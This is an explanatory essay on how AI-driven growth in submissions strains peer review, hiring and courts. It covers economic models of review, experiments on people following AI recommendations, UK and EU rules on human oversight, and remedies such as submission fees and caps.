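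In the model with one journal, desk rejection helps authors, readers and reviewers if the editor's first impression is fairly accurate. Journals that share reviewers probably desk-reject too few papers, because each gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests, while some of the harm from tiring reviewers falls on the other journals.

AI doesn't appear in this model, and it isn't obvious where it would fit. The model's cost is for submitting a finished paper, not writing one, so easier writing wouldn't reduce it much. AI adds to the reviewing load mainly by increasing the number of papers, which the model fixes at one per author. The model also fixes the quality of each paper, so authors can't respond to careless reviewing by writing less carefully. Bergstrom and Gross call this assumption of fixed quality perhaps their most important simplification.

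Decent evidence supports part of the loop. Editors now invite many more people to review than they did in 2018, as one would expect if they were reaching further down their lists. It is less clear that reviews became noisier as a result, or that authors noticed and took more chances. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) points out that much of the noise predates AI, since the two NeurIPS committees that disagreed so much did so in 2014. In the paper's model, doubling the noise lowers quality by 22%, mostly through wrong acceptances and rejections of borderline papers.

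### Is there a tipping point?

The loop reaches its tipping point when each extra submission attracts one more. Below that point, growth levels off. Suppose 100 extra submissions make reviews noisy enough to attract another 50, which attract another 25, and so on. The total settles at 200 extra submissions. If each 100 attracted 90 more, the total would settle at 1,000. If each 100 attracted 100 or more, submissions would keep growing until everyone who could submit had done so.

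Bergstrom and Gross mostly describe a loop below that point. A change that makes publishing more valuable increases submissions by more than it would if reviewers never got tired. After a temporary surge, submissions and noise return to their old levels, but more slowly. They suggest this as one reason reviewers' habits still haven't recovered from the pandemic. In an interview with UW News, they said peer review "isn't going to suddenly collapse", although they expect a few more cracks.

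*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds a tipping point in a model where both authors and reviewers can take shortcuts. Authors either do exploratory research or write whatever is most likely to be accepted. Reviewers either check carefully or go by appearances. In each group, the choice that currently brings the greater reward becomes more common.

In the model's example, acceptance is worth 1, an exploratory paper costs 0.2 to produce, and an acceptance-oriented one costs 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and superficial reviewers swap those rates. If all reviewers are careful, an exploratory paper nets its author 0.45 on average and an acceptance-oriented one nets 0.35. If a quarter of reviews are superficial, both net 0.40. Beyond a quarter, authors do better by aiming for acceptance. Once more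 than half of authors do so, reviewers start to prefer superficial reviewing, because careful reviewing has become too much work.

If both shares are above these thresholds, each group pushes the other further away from careful work until nobody does it. If both are below, the community goes back to exploratory research and careful review. If only one is above, the outcome depends on where the two groups start and which adjusts faster.

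The acceptance rate is 65% in both outcomes, so a count of publications wouldn't show the difference. But if an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 60% as much to science as an exploratory one, the published work is worth 40% less in the "bad" outcome. The 60% is an assumption, like all the other numbers. When Liu and colleagues raised it to 120%, authors and reviewers behaved exactly as before, but the "bad" outcome became the better one.

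Making papers easier to produce can remove the good outcome entirely. If acceptance-oriented authors write two papers for every exploratory one, their payoff is 0.70, against 0.45 for exploratory authors, even when every reviewer is careful. Writing 29% more papers would be enough to put them ahead, which is less than the 36% increase that Kusumegi and colleagues found among AI users on arXiv. This mainly shows how sensitive the example is. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so the example is little help in judging how close real journals are to losing the good outcome.

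### Who still gets read

Readers usually know something about a paper before they open it, such as who wrote it. Kuhle (2026) models this in *AI-Augmented Research* by giving each author a reputation, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Readers can ignore a paper, trust it without checking, or verify it and use it only if it is correct.

Let *V* be the value of using a correct result, *D* the damage from using a wrong one, and *c* the cost of checking. For an author with reputation *ρ*, the average payoffs are:

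- ignoring the paper: 0
- trusting it: *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D*
- verifying it: *ρV* − *c*

Verifying is at least as good as ignoring when *ρ* is at least *c*/*V*. It is better than trusting when the damage it prevents, (1 − *ρ*)*D*, is more than *c*, which happens when *ρ* is below 1 − *c*/*D*. So readers ignore authors whose *ρ* is below *c*/*V*, trust those whose *ρ* is above 1 − *c*/*D*, and verify the work of those in between.

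If *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. When checking costs 0.2, a paper by an author with reputation 0.8 is worth 0.6 to a reader who verifies it and 0.4 to one who trusts it. When checking costs 0.5, verifying is worth only 0.3, so the reader is better off trusting the author. The same increase leads readers to ignore a paper by an author with reputation 0.4, which they would have verified at the lower cost.

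In this model, checking a paper uses some of a field's limited attention, and *c* reflects what readers give up by not spending that attention on another paper. When writing becomes easier, authors write more papers, attention becomes more valuable, and *c* rises.

| Cost of checking | Reputations that readers verify | Share of papers verified | Fall in writing cost that leads to this |
|---|---|---|---|
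| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 29% | 73% |
| 2/3 | none | none | 100% |

(The last two columns are calculated from Kuhle's formulas. They assume that reputations are evenly spread, that an author gains 1 from every paper and another 1 if readers use it, and that readers could only just check everything to begin with.)

The two cutoffs meet when *c* reaches *VD*/(*V* + *D*), which is 2/3 here. Readers then trust everyone with a reputation above 2/3 and ignore everyone else. On the way to this limit, they still check as many papers as before, but the total number of papers keeps growing, so the share they check approaches zero.

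In a journal, ignoring a paper corresponds to desk rejection, and trusting it corresponds to accepting it on the author's name. Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment in which referees all read the same paper. Of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's name on it, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only a junior co-author's name. This is strong evidence that reputation affects referees, but not that AI has made them rely on it more, since the experiment came before ChatGPT.

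If a journal hid authors' names, as many conferences do, referees would still have too little time to check everything and would presumably use some other shortcut to choose what to check. Journals can also add time for review. *Organization Science* roughly doubled its number of editors, which in the model would offset a halving of the effort needed to write a paper, but few journals could double their editors a second time.

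The model probably understates one problem, because reputations in it never change. A newcomer can't earn a better reputation if nobody reads their work. A famous author whom nobody checks could become careless, and readers might not find out for years.

### When many papers copy the same AI

Readers who can't keep up with the papers might ask an AI to summarize them. Kuhle considers a question with two possible answers and a summary that reports the answer most papers give. Careful papers are each right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. A share *s* of the papers adopt one AI system's answer, so they are either all right or all wrong.

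The majority is right whenever the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, the only correct papers are a share (1 − *s*)*q* of the total, all of them careful, and they form a majority only if *s* is below 1 − 1/(2*q*).

Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time. The limit on copying is then 37.5%. At that limit, 375 of every 1,000 papers copy the AI and 625 are careful. Of the careful papers, 500 are right, which is exactly half of all the papers. With any more copying, the summary repeats the AI's mistake. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the summary's error rate jumps from almost zero to 10% once copying passes the limit, and everyone who uses the summary makes the same mistakes. Kuhle calls this a captured consensus.

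AI referees can make it worse. Suppose they accept every paper that agrees with the AI's answer, but only a share *r* of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, the papers that disagree are the correct ones. The limit falls to 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)), which is about 17% if *q* is 0.8 and *r* is one half. At that limit, if the AI is wrong, 167 of every 1,000 papers copy its answer and 833 are careful, of which about 667 are right. The referees accept half of the correct papers, or about 333. They also accept about 333 wrong ones, made up of the 167 copies and the 167 careful papers that are wrong.

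If the referees accept fewer than a quarter of dissenting papers, the summary repeats the AI's mistakes even if no author uses AI.

Kuhle's remedy is to have the summary draw on preprints, which no referee has filtered. This restores the limit of 37.5%, and the journals can still certify individual papers for people to read. It doesn't help once copying exceeds that limit, because the summary would then have to recognize the copies and give them less weight. If three-quarters of papers copied the AI, each copy would have to count less than a fifth as much as a careful paper.

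Preprint servers are also filling up. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Kuhle points out that this brings back the filter preprints were supposed to avoid. It probably does little harm in this case, because these papers mostly discuss evidence from other papers.

The 37.5% limit isn't comparable to the share of papers that contain AI writing, because a researcher who runs a careful experiment and has AI write it up counts as careful here. If only half of AI-written papers adopt the AI's answer and the rest report independent work, the limit for AI-written papers doubles to 75%. Detectors can't measure how often AI-written papers adopt the AI's answer, so nobody knows how close any field is to the limit.

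The assumption that careful papers make independent mistakes is too optimistic. Researchers in the same field share datasets, methods and fashionable ideas, so most of them can be wrong together even without AI. On the other hand, many questions have more than two possible answers. If the careful papers that go wrong scatter among many answers, the correct answer only has to be the most common one. With *q* still at 80%, copying would have to reach about 44% before the AI's mistake became more common than the correct answer.

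The evidence on AI referees is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges mark correct answers wrong when they would have answered differently themselves, which is what Kuhle assumes. But most of the models in Verma's test accepted nearly every paper, so they can't have rejected much dissent. A referee that reruns the analysis should also be easier to persuade with good evidence, which would move the limit back toward 37.5%.

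### An editor who makes the best possible choices

In Achim's model, review can get worse even when the editor always makes the best use of the available information.

In this model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor doesn't. The editor can see a paper's scope (how ambitious and extensive it is) and announces in advance how deeply papers of each scope will be reviewed. Broader papers take more of the reviewers' time. Reviewers are volunteers who give more hours when each hour establishes more knowledge. AI makes it easier for researchers to broaden a paper, but doesn't make it easier for reviewers to give their time.

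A paper's scope works as a costly signal, like education in Spence's model, except that reviewers have to check it. Suppose the review meant for strong papers is worth 10 more to a weak researcher than the usual one, and each extra experiment costs that researcher 2. The editor can keep weak researchers out of that review by requiring more than five extra experiments. If AI cuts the cost to 0.5, the editor has to require more than 20, and at 0.1, more than 100. Reviewers have to check them all. Achim proves that as the cost keeps falling, preserving a fixed difference in value like this one eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

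The editor therefore has to make the terms offered to strong researchers less attractive to weak ones, so strong papers get less scrutiny than would be most productive and weak papers get more. Eventually the editor may treat all papers the same. An hour of reviewing then produces less knowledge, so reviewers volunteer fewer hours, which adds to the loss. In one version of the model, if 1% more reviewer time would produce 0.5% more knowledge, the drop in volunteered hours makes the loss about a third larger.

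In the model, once technology passes some level, cheaper production never increases verified knowledge or reviewer time and may reduce both. The decline can level off once the editor treats everyone alike, but under other assumptions about which papers are efficient to review, it continues indefinitely. The model doesn't determine where that level is, and cheaper production could benefit everyone before technology reaches it. Even afterward, society as a whole might still gain because researchers spend less on producing each paper.

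The least realistic assumption is that researchers want deep scrutiny because it establishes the value of their work. Some do, but many would be happy with a quick acceptance. If weak authors feared scrutiny, reviewing ambitious papers more deeply would deter them, and the editor wouldn't need to withhold deeper review.

Editors also know more about a paper than its scope, and those at *Organization Science* can evidently still spot many papers that don't belong there. The roughly flat supply of reviews would fit the plateau, but the shortage began before ChatGPT, and people may simply be busy. At conferences that require authors to review, the supply depends little on volunteering.

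### If checking gets cheaper faster

In all of these models, the decline can also reverse. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, more accurate reviews make authors more selective about what they submit, which leaves reviewers with fewer papers and more time for each. In Liu and colleagues' model, either side can recover if careful reviewing becomes easy enough that reviewers prefer it even when most authors are taking shortcuts.

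Achim's result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Making papers easier to produce then never reduces verified knowledge and may increase it. Better information before review helps even if it is imperfect, as does any tool that saves reviewers time. Automated checks of code, calculations or proofs could improve that information and save time.

Kuhle gives the most exact condition. Which authors get read depends only on the field's total attention, multiplied by the effort of writing a paper and divided by the attention needed to check one. If AI reduces both the effort of writing and the attention needed for checking to a tenth, readers check ten times as many papers, but they ignore and trust the same authors as before. More lesser-known authors get read only if the attention needed for checking falls by a larger proportion than the effort of writing.

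Kuhle's example of this race starts with readers verifying reputations from about 0.35 to 0.82. Here is what happens when the cost of writing halves:

| Attention needed for a check | Reputations that readers verify |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Falls by half | about 0.35 to 0.82 |
| Falls by three-quarters | all of them |

It isn't obvious that AI is cutting the cost of writing papers more than the cost of reviewing them. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the site. In Kuhle's model, authors would increase their output that much if the cost of a paper fell by about 26% to 38%. The fall is probably larger with today's AI, but research still involves a lot of work besides writing. The AAAI conference's AI reviews cost less than $1 each, while a careful human review takes hours.

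Kuhle's model assumes perfect checks, but those AI reviews caught 64% of planted errors. With *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, a free, perfect check would make every author worth reading. If the free check caught 64% of errors, only authors with a reputation of at least about 0.42 would be worth reading. That cutoff is well below the 2/3 that applies when nobody checks, but it still excludes many authors. The real cutoff would be higher if the AI checker tends to miss the errors that AI authors make.

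Whether AI helps reviewers more than writers may also depend on what is being checked. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, argues that automation gives checkers a lasting advantage where they can test a claim against the facts, for example by running the code or looking up a citation. Where a reviewer is judging how convincing a paper sounds, the same technology helps the writer just as much. This fits the record so far, in which AI reviewers have been better at finding specific errors than at judging importance. So the work needed to find a wrong number may be falling faster than the work needed to write a paper, while deciding which correct papers matter takes almost as much work as before.

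*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that if AI increases the number of claims in a field without increasing its capacity to check them, acceptance should become a worse guide to truth. It suggests testing this by comparing fields and journals to see whether more papers later turn out to be unreliable where checking has fallen behind.

### Employers and courts

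Hiring fits Kuhle's reading rule quite well. On Freelancer.com, the share of applications that employers probably looked at fell from about 41% to 27% after ChatGPT's release, and employers gave more weight to reputation. But in the model, reputation is an accurate probability, whereas Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that it is a poor guide to a freelancer's ability. Employers who rely on it will make more mistakes than Kuhle's readers and overlook many good newcomers.

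The self-screening in Bergstrom and Gross's model applies to jobs too, since an employer has a fixed number of openings. If applying takes almost no effort, even a tiny chance of success makes it worthwhile, so self-screening disappears however accurately the employer judges applicants. Employers pay their recruiters and can hire more of them, so the loop from tired reviewers back to more applications matters less in hiring, and Achim's volunteers have no equivalent there. The weakening of a signal that takes effort to send clearly does carry over to hiring.

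Employers may also be the first to see the race reverse. An AI interview checks an applicant's skills without taking a recruiter's time, and it makes applying take more effort again. But that also puts off some good applicants, so it screens people less precisely than when they know their own chances and decide whether to apply on that basis.

Courts are harder to fit into any of these models. Judges don't pick the best 20% of cases, can't ignore unknown plaintiffs, and aren't volunteers who can quit. The models apply best to the decision to file. Suppose a claim is worth $20,000 and bringing it costs $2,000 in fees and effort. Filing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 10%. If AI reduces the cost to $500, that threshold falls to 2.5%. This should lead to many more weak cases, but Shah and Levy found only a small rise in dismissals, perhaps because people have little idea of their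 chances.

If judges give each case less attention, their decisions could become noisier, which might encourage more people to gamble on a weak claim. The court records don't show whether this is happening.

Contested cases have a big advantage over journals because each one comes with an opponent who can check the filings, so the capacity for checking grows with the number of cases. In Kuhle's model, the verified band would not shrink if attention grew as fast as the number of filings. An opponent who never responds or doesn't check adds no such capacity.

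In court, the captured consensus could form from a single opinion, whereas a scientific summary goes wrong only after many papers have copied the same mistake. Judges don't count how many briefs support each answer. If both sides' AI systems misread the law in the same way, neither side would object, and an appeals court opinion that adopted the mistake could bind the lower courts under it.

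## When does human approval still amount to a check?

Many rules on AI in review require a person to make the final decision, but that alone doesn't guarantee much. The judge in *Fitch* and the lawyers in the Aberdeen dispute were all supposed to check what AI had helped write, and made-up material still got through. Signing a decision makes someone responsible for it, but they can sign without reading what they are approving.

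Approval is a check only if the person would probably notice a bad recommendation and stop it. That depends on several conditions, and an organization can test for each of them:

| What the person needs | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Time to look | Compare the time spent on each case with the time a careful reading takes |
| The underlying material | See whether the person opened the paper, résumé or cited case, or only the AI's summary |
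| The skill to judge it | Plant errors in some cases and count how many the person finds without AI |
| A view formed before seeing the AI's | Have the person record a provisional decision first |
| Power to overrule | See whether overrides stand, and whether they take more paperwork than approvals |
| Consequences for being wrong | See whether anyone checks the decisions later and tells the person the results |

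Experiments that use recommendations the researchers know to be biased or wrong are more informative about human review than the rate at which people overrule the AI alone. Someone who overrules 2% of recommendations may be approving everything that looks normal, or may be working with an AI that is right 98% of the time.

### Choosing from five résumés

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 online workers in the US act as recruiters. They were not professional recruiters, though many had a little hiring experience. In each round they read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

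Everyone did the first round without AI. After that, recommendations appeared alongside the résumés. The researchers had written them to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was about as strong as the bias the researchers had measured in real models, though for some participants they reversed its direction. The severely biased "AI" recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

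| Recommendations | How often the AI favored White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants overruled the severely biased AI about 10% of the time and agreed with it the other 90%. But someone who ignored the AI completely would still have agreed with it about half the time by chance. A 90% agreement rate is therefore what we would expect if roughly 80% of people followed the AI and the other 20% ignored it.

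Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants had no strong reason to reject any recommendation, and following one didn't put a weaker candidate on the shortlist. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would approve an unqualified candidate.

The study does show why approving one case at a time is a poor way to catch bias. An AI that recommends two White candidates for one job may well be right. The bias becomes visible only over many jobs, and each participant saw the severely biased AI once, so even a careful recruiter with plenty of time could miss it.

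Doubting the AI did little to stop people from following it. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favor White candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. These results were exploratory.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Following bad advice clearly does harm when a question has a right answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

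In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and confidently argue for the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions.

People working alone got 45.8% right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Chatbot users were also more confident (77%, against 65% for those working alone), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

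The later experiments tested two of the conditions in the table at the start of this section. One, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. The other, with 450 people, paid some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. Here is how often people who had consulted the chatbot overruled it:

| Experiment | Overruled correct answers | Overruled wrong answers |
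|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 7% | 20% |
| Second, no time limit | 20% | 25% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 33% | 28% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 12% | 20% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 8% | 42% |

When people had 30 seconds, they overruled the chatbot fairly often, but they rejected correct answers at least as often as wrong ones. Some may have run out of time, but a rushed reviewer who sometimes rejects answers isn't necessarily checking them.

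Pay and feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, and people also rejected fewer correct ones. But they still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Review institutions would also struggle to provide similar feedback, because an editor may learn only years later that a paper was wrong, if ever, and an employer almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

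Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% rate of accepting wrong answers in the first experiment probably overstates how often this happens. People working alone got 54% of the questions wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer as the chatbot, so some of the people who agreed with it would have made that mistake anyway. This is still bad for review, because a person who makes the same mistakes as the AI can't catch them, however independent they are.

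Results from puzzles may also not apply to reviewing manuscripts or legal briefs. Professionals know more about their subjects than these participants knew about puzzles, which should help them, but they also have far more to read, which should make it more tempting to rely on AI.

### AI that comments on a finished review

In both of these studies, people could see the AI's opinion before they had made up their minds. In the ICLR trial mentioned earlier, by contrast, reviewers submitted a complete review before the AI commented on it (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). The organizers had randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for AI feedback, and the AI commented on most of these an hour after they were submitted.

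The system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, checked each review for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It wasn't supposed to add criticisms of its own, and it never saw the reviewer's scores. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The AI pointed out that the paper already had results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Neither the authors nor the area chairs handling the papers saw the AI's comments.

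Some of the 27% of reviewers who revised their reviews after getting comments would have done so anyway, since 9.4% of the control group did. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. This comparison included only reviews that had adopted most of the AI's suggestions, so it shows that the suggestions were good when people used them.

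ICLR reviewers adopted only about 18% of the AI's suggestions, whereas people in the first puzzle experiment accepted 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers. Conference reviewers may be harder to sway, but the effort of agreeing also differed. Agreeing with the chatbot saved people from solving a puzzle, while agreeing with the AI at ICLR meant rewriting part of a review. A tired reviewer who did nothing kept their own opinion. It seems safer to design review so that doing nothing leaves the person's judgment in place.

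The trial compared AI comments with no comments, so it can't show that this order works better than giving reviewers an AI review at the start. The order preserves a human opinion only if a human wrote the first draft, and some reviewers were probably already using AI to write theirs.

The acceptance rates don't show whether the comments led to better decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. ICLR could have chosen better papers while accepting a similar share, but the trial had no way to measure that. The comments also gave reviewers more work, so this use of AI does little for a conference that is short of reviewers.

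### An editor with suspicions

In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) describes guest-editing a paper with solid data and weaker theory. Nesseler picked two reviewers who knew the theory well. Both recommended rejection, but their reports focused on the statistics, and both ended by asking for more on ethics, which the paper already covered.

Nesseler suspected that AI had written much of both reports and asked the chief editor what to do. The editor said to treat them as genuine unless the reviewers had ticked a box declaring AI use. Nesseler wouldn't reject the paper based on those reports and stepped down, expecting that a replacement would.

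The suspicion may have been wrong, since people write odd reviews too. But Nesseler had read the paper and formed an opinion before opening the reports, which is probably why the mismatch was so noticeable. As an editor, Nesseler met most of the conditions for a real check, but the journal left little room to act on the suspicion.

### What counts as human involvement in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Whether the restriction applies therefore depends on how much a person does in making the decision. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, but has since rewritten this rule so that a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

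Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains what that means. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
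- take into account the data behind the decision

A person should check every decision before it takes effect, and the organization should keep a record. Spot checks don't count, because they leave some decisions with no human involvement. In one example from the draft, a manager looks at an employee's attendance data after a clocking-in system flags it, then decides whether to issue a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement, but designing the system or typing in the data doesn't.

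The new UK rules took effect on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that they replace a general ban, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system based on safeguards. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft guidance on May 29, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code.

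The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include tools for screening job applicants and tools that help judges research and apply the law. Software for reviewing scholarly papers isn't on the list. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them, and to help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers and courts that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

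These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the date to December 2, 2027. The main reason was that technical standards weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cooley also lists August 2, 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could matter for courts.

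The UK draft and these two articles deal fairly well with reviewers' power to overrule and their skill to judge. They don't require reviewers to form a view before seeing the AI's, spend a minimum time looking, or face consequences for approving a bad recommendation. Wilson and colleagues' participants had the résumés in front of them and made every choice themselves. An employer could copy that arrangement, add some training, arguably satisfy the UK draft, and still pass on the AI's bias.

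The AI Act's emphasis on awareness looks weak because participants who thought little of the AI still followed it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. The puzzle experiments support the point about context, since time limits, pay and feedback all changed how well people used the same chatbot. An employer or a court controls these conditions more than a developer does.

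Requiring a person to consider every case is also impractical when there are many cases. Reviewing the 34,493 applications for the engineering job would take 575 hours at one minute each, or about 14 weeks of full-time work, and one minute isn't long enough for much of a check. An employer with that many applications will probably let software reject most of them. It would be better to treat those rejections as automated, and give applicants a real way to challenge them, than to pay someone to click through the list.

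### When junior reviewers stop reviewing

People need to know how to judge work before they can overrule an AI's assessment of it, and they learn this partly by reviewing. Baumann and colleagues warn that automating peer review could automate the skills scientists will need most as AI produces more research.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. Those doctors had already learned to diagnose, but a junior researcher who has always asked a model what is wrong with a paper may never learn to judge one without it.

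The damage would be slow and easy to miss. If 5% of a field's experienced reviewers retired each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would remain after ten years and about 20% after thirty. For the first decade or so, the field would still seem to have enough competent people to approve AI reviews.

Human reviewers may not have much skill at finding errors to lose. The *BMJ* reviewers described earlier missed most of the planted errors, and training barely helped. AI reviewers already find specific mistakes well, so losing some human practice at this may not do serious harm. Judging which results matter is harder to hand over, and probably difficult to learn without having examined many papers closely.

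Junior reviewers could write their own review first and then compare it with an AI's. They would keep practicing and see what they had missed. But this takes as long as reviewing without AI, so a busy conference would have to value the training enough to allow time for it.

### If the AI is usually right

Human approval can slow decisions without making them more accurate. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. In their first experiment, people with access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time answered about 51% of questions correctly overall, compared with 46% for people working alone.

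Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right and a person has to approve each one. At the rates in that experiment, the person would overrule 66 of the correct decisions and 20 of the wrong ones. Even if the person corrected all 20, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 85%. Approval would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 73% of the time. With the pay and feedback of the third experiment, that threshold would be about 84%.

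These figures are only illustrative. People would probably overrule a good AI less often than one that is wrong half the time, and a specialist should be better at telling which answers to reject. But the objection is right that a person with the final say can do harm. GPT-5 applied the law more reliably than federal judges in the simulated car accident case, so giving those judges a veto would probably make the results worse if the aim is to apply the rule as written.

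An override doesn't have to be final, though. If a second reviewer carefully and correctly resolved the 86 disagreements in the example, accuracy would rise to 92%, with 86 careful reviews instead of 1,000. The first reviewer would be useful for finding doubtful cases, even though their own verdicts were often wrong.

People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. A judge has discretion to soften a harsh rule, and a litigant can ask the judge to explain a ruling and can appeal it. These reasons apply only if the judge has considered the case.

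Where accuracy is the main aim and the AI is better at the task, checking the system makes more sense than having a person approve each result. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes one such proposal, by a researcher named Green, which would require an institution to justify using an AI system and to evaluate it, subject to democratic review. Such an evaluation could compare thousands of decisions at once, which is how Wilson and colleagues could detect a bias that none of their participants could measure.

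## Which rules could keep human checking worthwhile?

A reviewer with the time, skill and authority to check one submission properly may still be unable to check 500. Review institutions can respond with rules about who may submit, how often, and with what evidence. Such a rule can be judged by whether it burdens careless submitters more than careful ones, so that submitting signals care; whether it saves reviewer capacity; and whether it adds a check whose errors are independent of the author's, so that the two don't miss the same mistakes. Most remedies do well on one or two of these criteria, and very few have a measured effect.

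### Submission fees

Some journals already charge authors for each paper they submit. Of the 500 economics journals Fourie (2026) examined in *The Price of Submission*, 113 charge a fee, with a median of $143. Among the top 50 journals, 68% charge, compared with 2% of the bottom 50.

A flat fee costs everyone the same per paper, but careless authors usually get less for it. At *Organization Science*, editors invited revisions of 11.9% of papers with little AI writing in the abstract and 3.2% of those with the most. At $143 per paper, authors in the first group would pay about $1,200 for each invitation and those in the second about $4,500.

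A fee deters only people who know their chances. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey of authors at a large computer science conference, who typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 25%. Fourie points out that a fee selects the papers whose authors most want to publish in that journal, which may not be the best papers. A fee also matters much more to someone without a research grant. In the census, 88 journals report a waiver for authors in low-income countries, but only 18 have a student rate.

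A fee at one journal may not save much reviewing overall. If the fee leads an author to try journals B, C and D instead of A, B and C, they use about as many referees as before. In Fourie's model, a fee saves reviewer capacity across the whole system only if authors give up sooner, make fewer attempts or switch to journals that use fewer referees.

The money could pay for more reviewing. If a journal sends half of its submissions to three referees each, it needs an average of 1.5 reports per submission, so a $143 fee on every submission would cover about $95 per report. Only ten journals in the census report paying referees in any form, and Fourie's data can't show whether payment would produce more or better reviews.

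Achim reports that *One Prompt, One Paper* (Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, 2026) shows that well-chosen fees can, in theory, prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions. Achim proposes charging more for more ambitious and extensive papers.

Suppose a journal reserves a deeper review for ambitious papers. Suppose also that, after subtracting the extra cost of producing such a paper, this review is worth 10 more than the usual one to a weak researcher and 16 more to a strong one. If the journal charges between 10 and 16 extra for ambitious papers, only strong researchers will choose the deeper review. A flat fee can't separate strong researchers from weak ones, because authors pay it whichever review they get. The surcharge also keeps working when AI can produce ambitious-looking papers with almost no effort.

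But the journal would have to know roughly what each kind of review is worth to each kind of author, and it would charge ambitious researchers the most, including those with no money. Journal fees are typically flat, as Achim notes, so this idea has no track record.

Flat fees have a long record in economics, but that record doesn't show how they work against AI text that takes little effort to produce. *California Management Review* may provide some evidence. According to Lawford, it introduced a fee on September 1, 2026, after finding that its caps on submissions weren't enough. The fee is still too new to show much.

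### Caps on submissions

A cap makes authors choose among their own papers. The editor doesn't have to detect AI or judge quality for this to work, and nobody pays. Several institutions have adopted caps since 2025, including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. These are some of the limits that Lawford lists, along with NIH's:

| Institution | Limit per person | Start |
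|---|---|---|
| NIH | six grant applications a year | September 2025 |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | annual quota, adjusted for co-authors | July 2026 |
| arXiv | two papers a month, with at most three in process | October 2026 |
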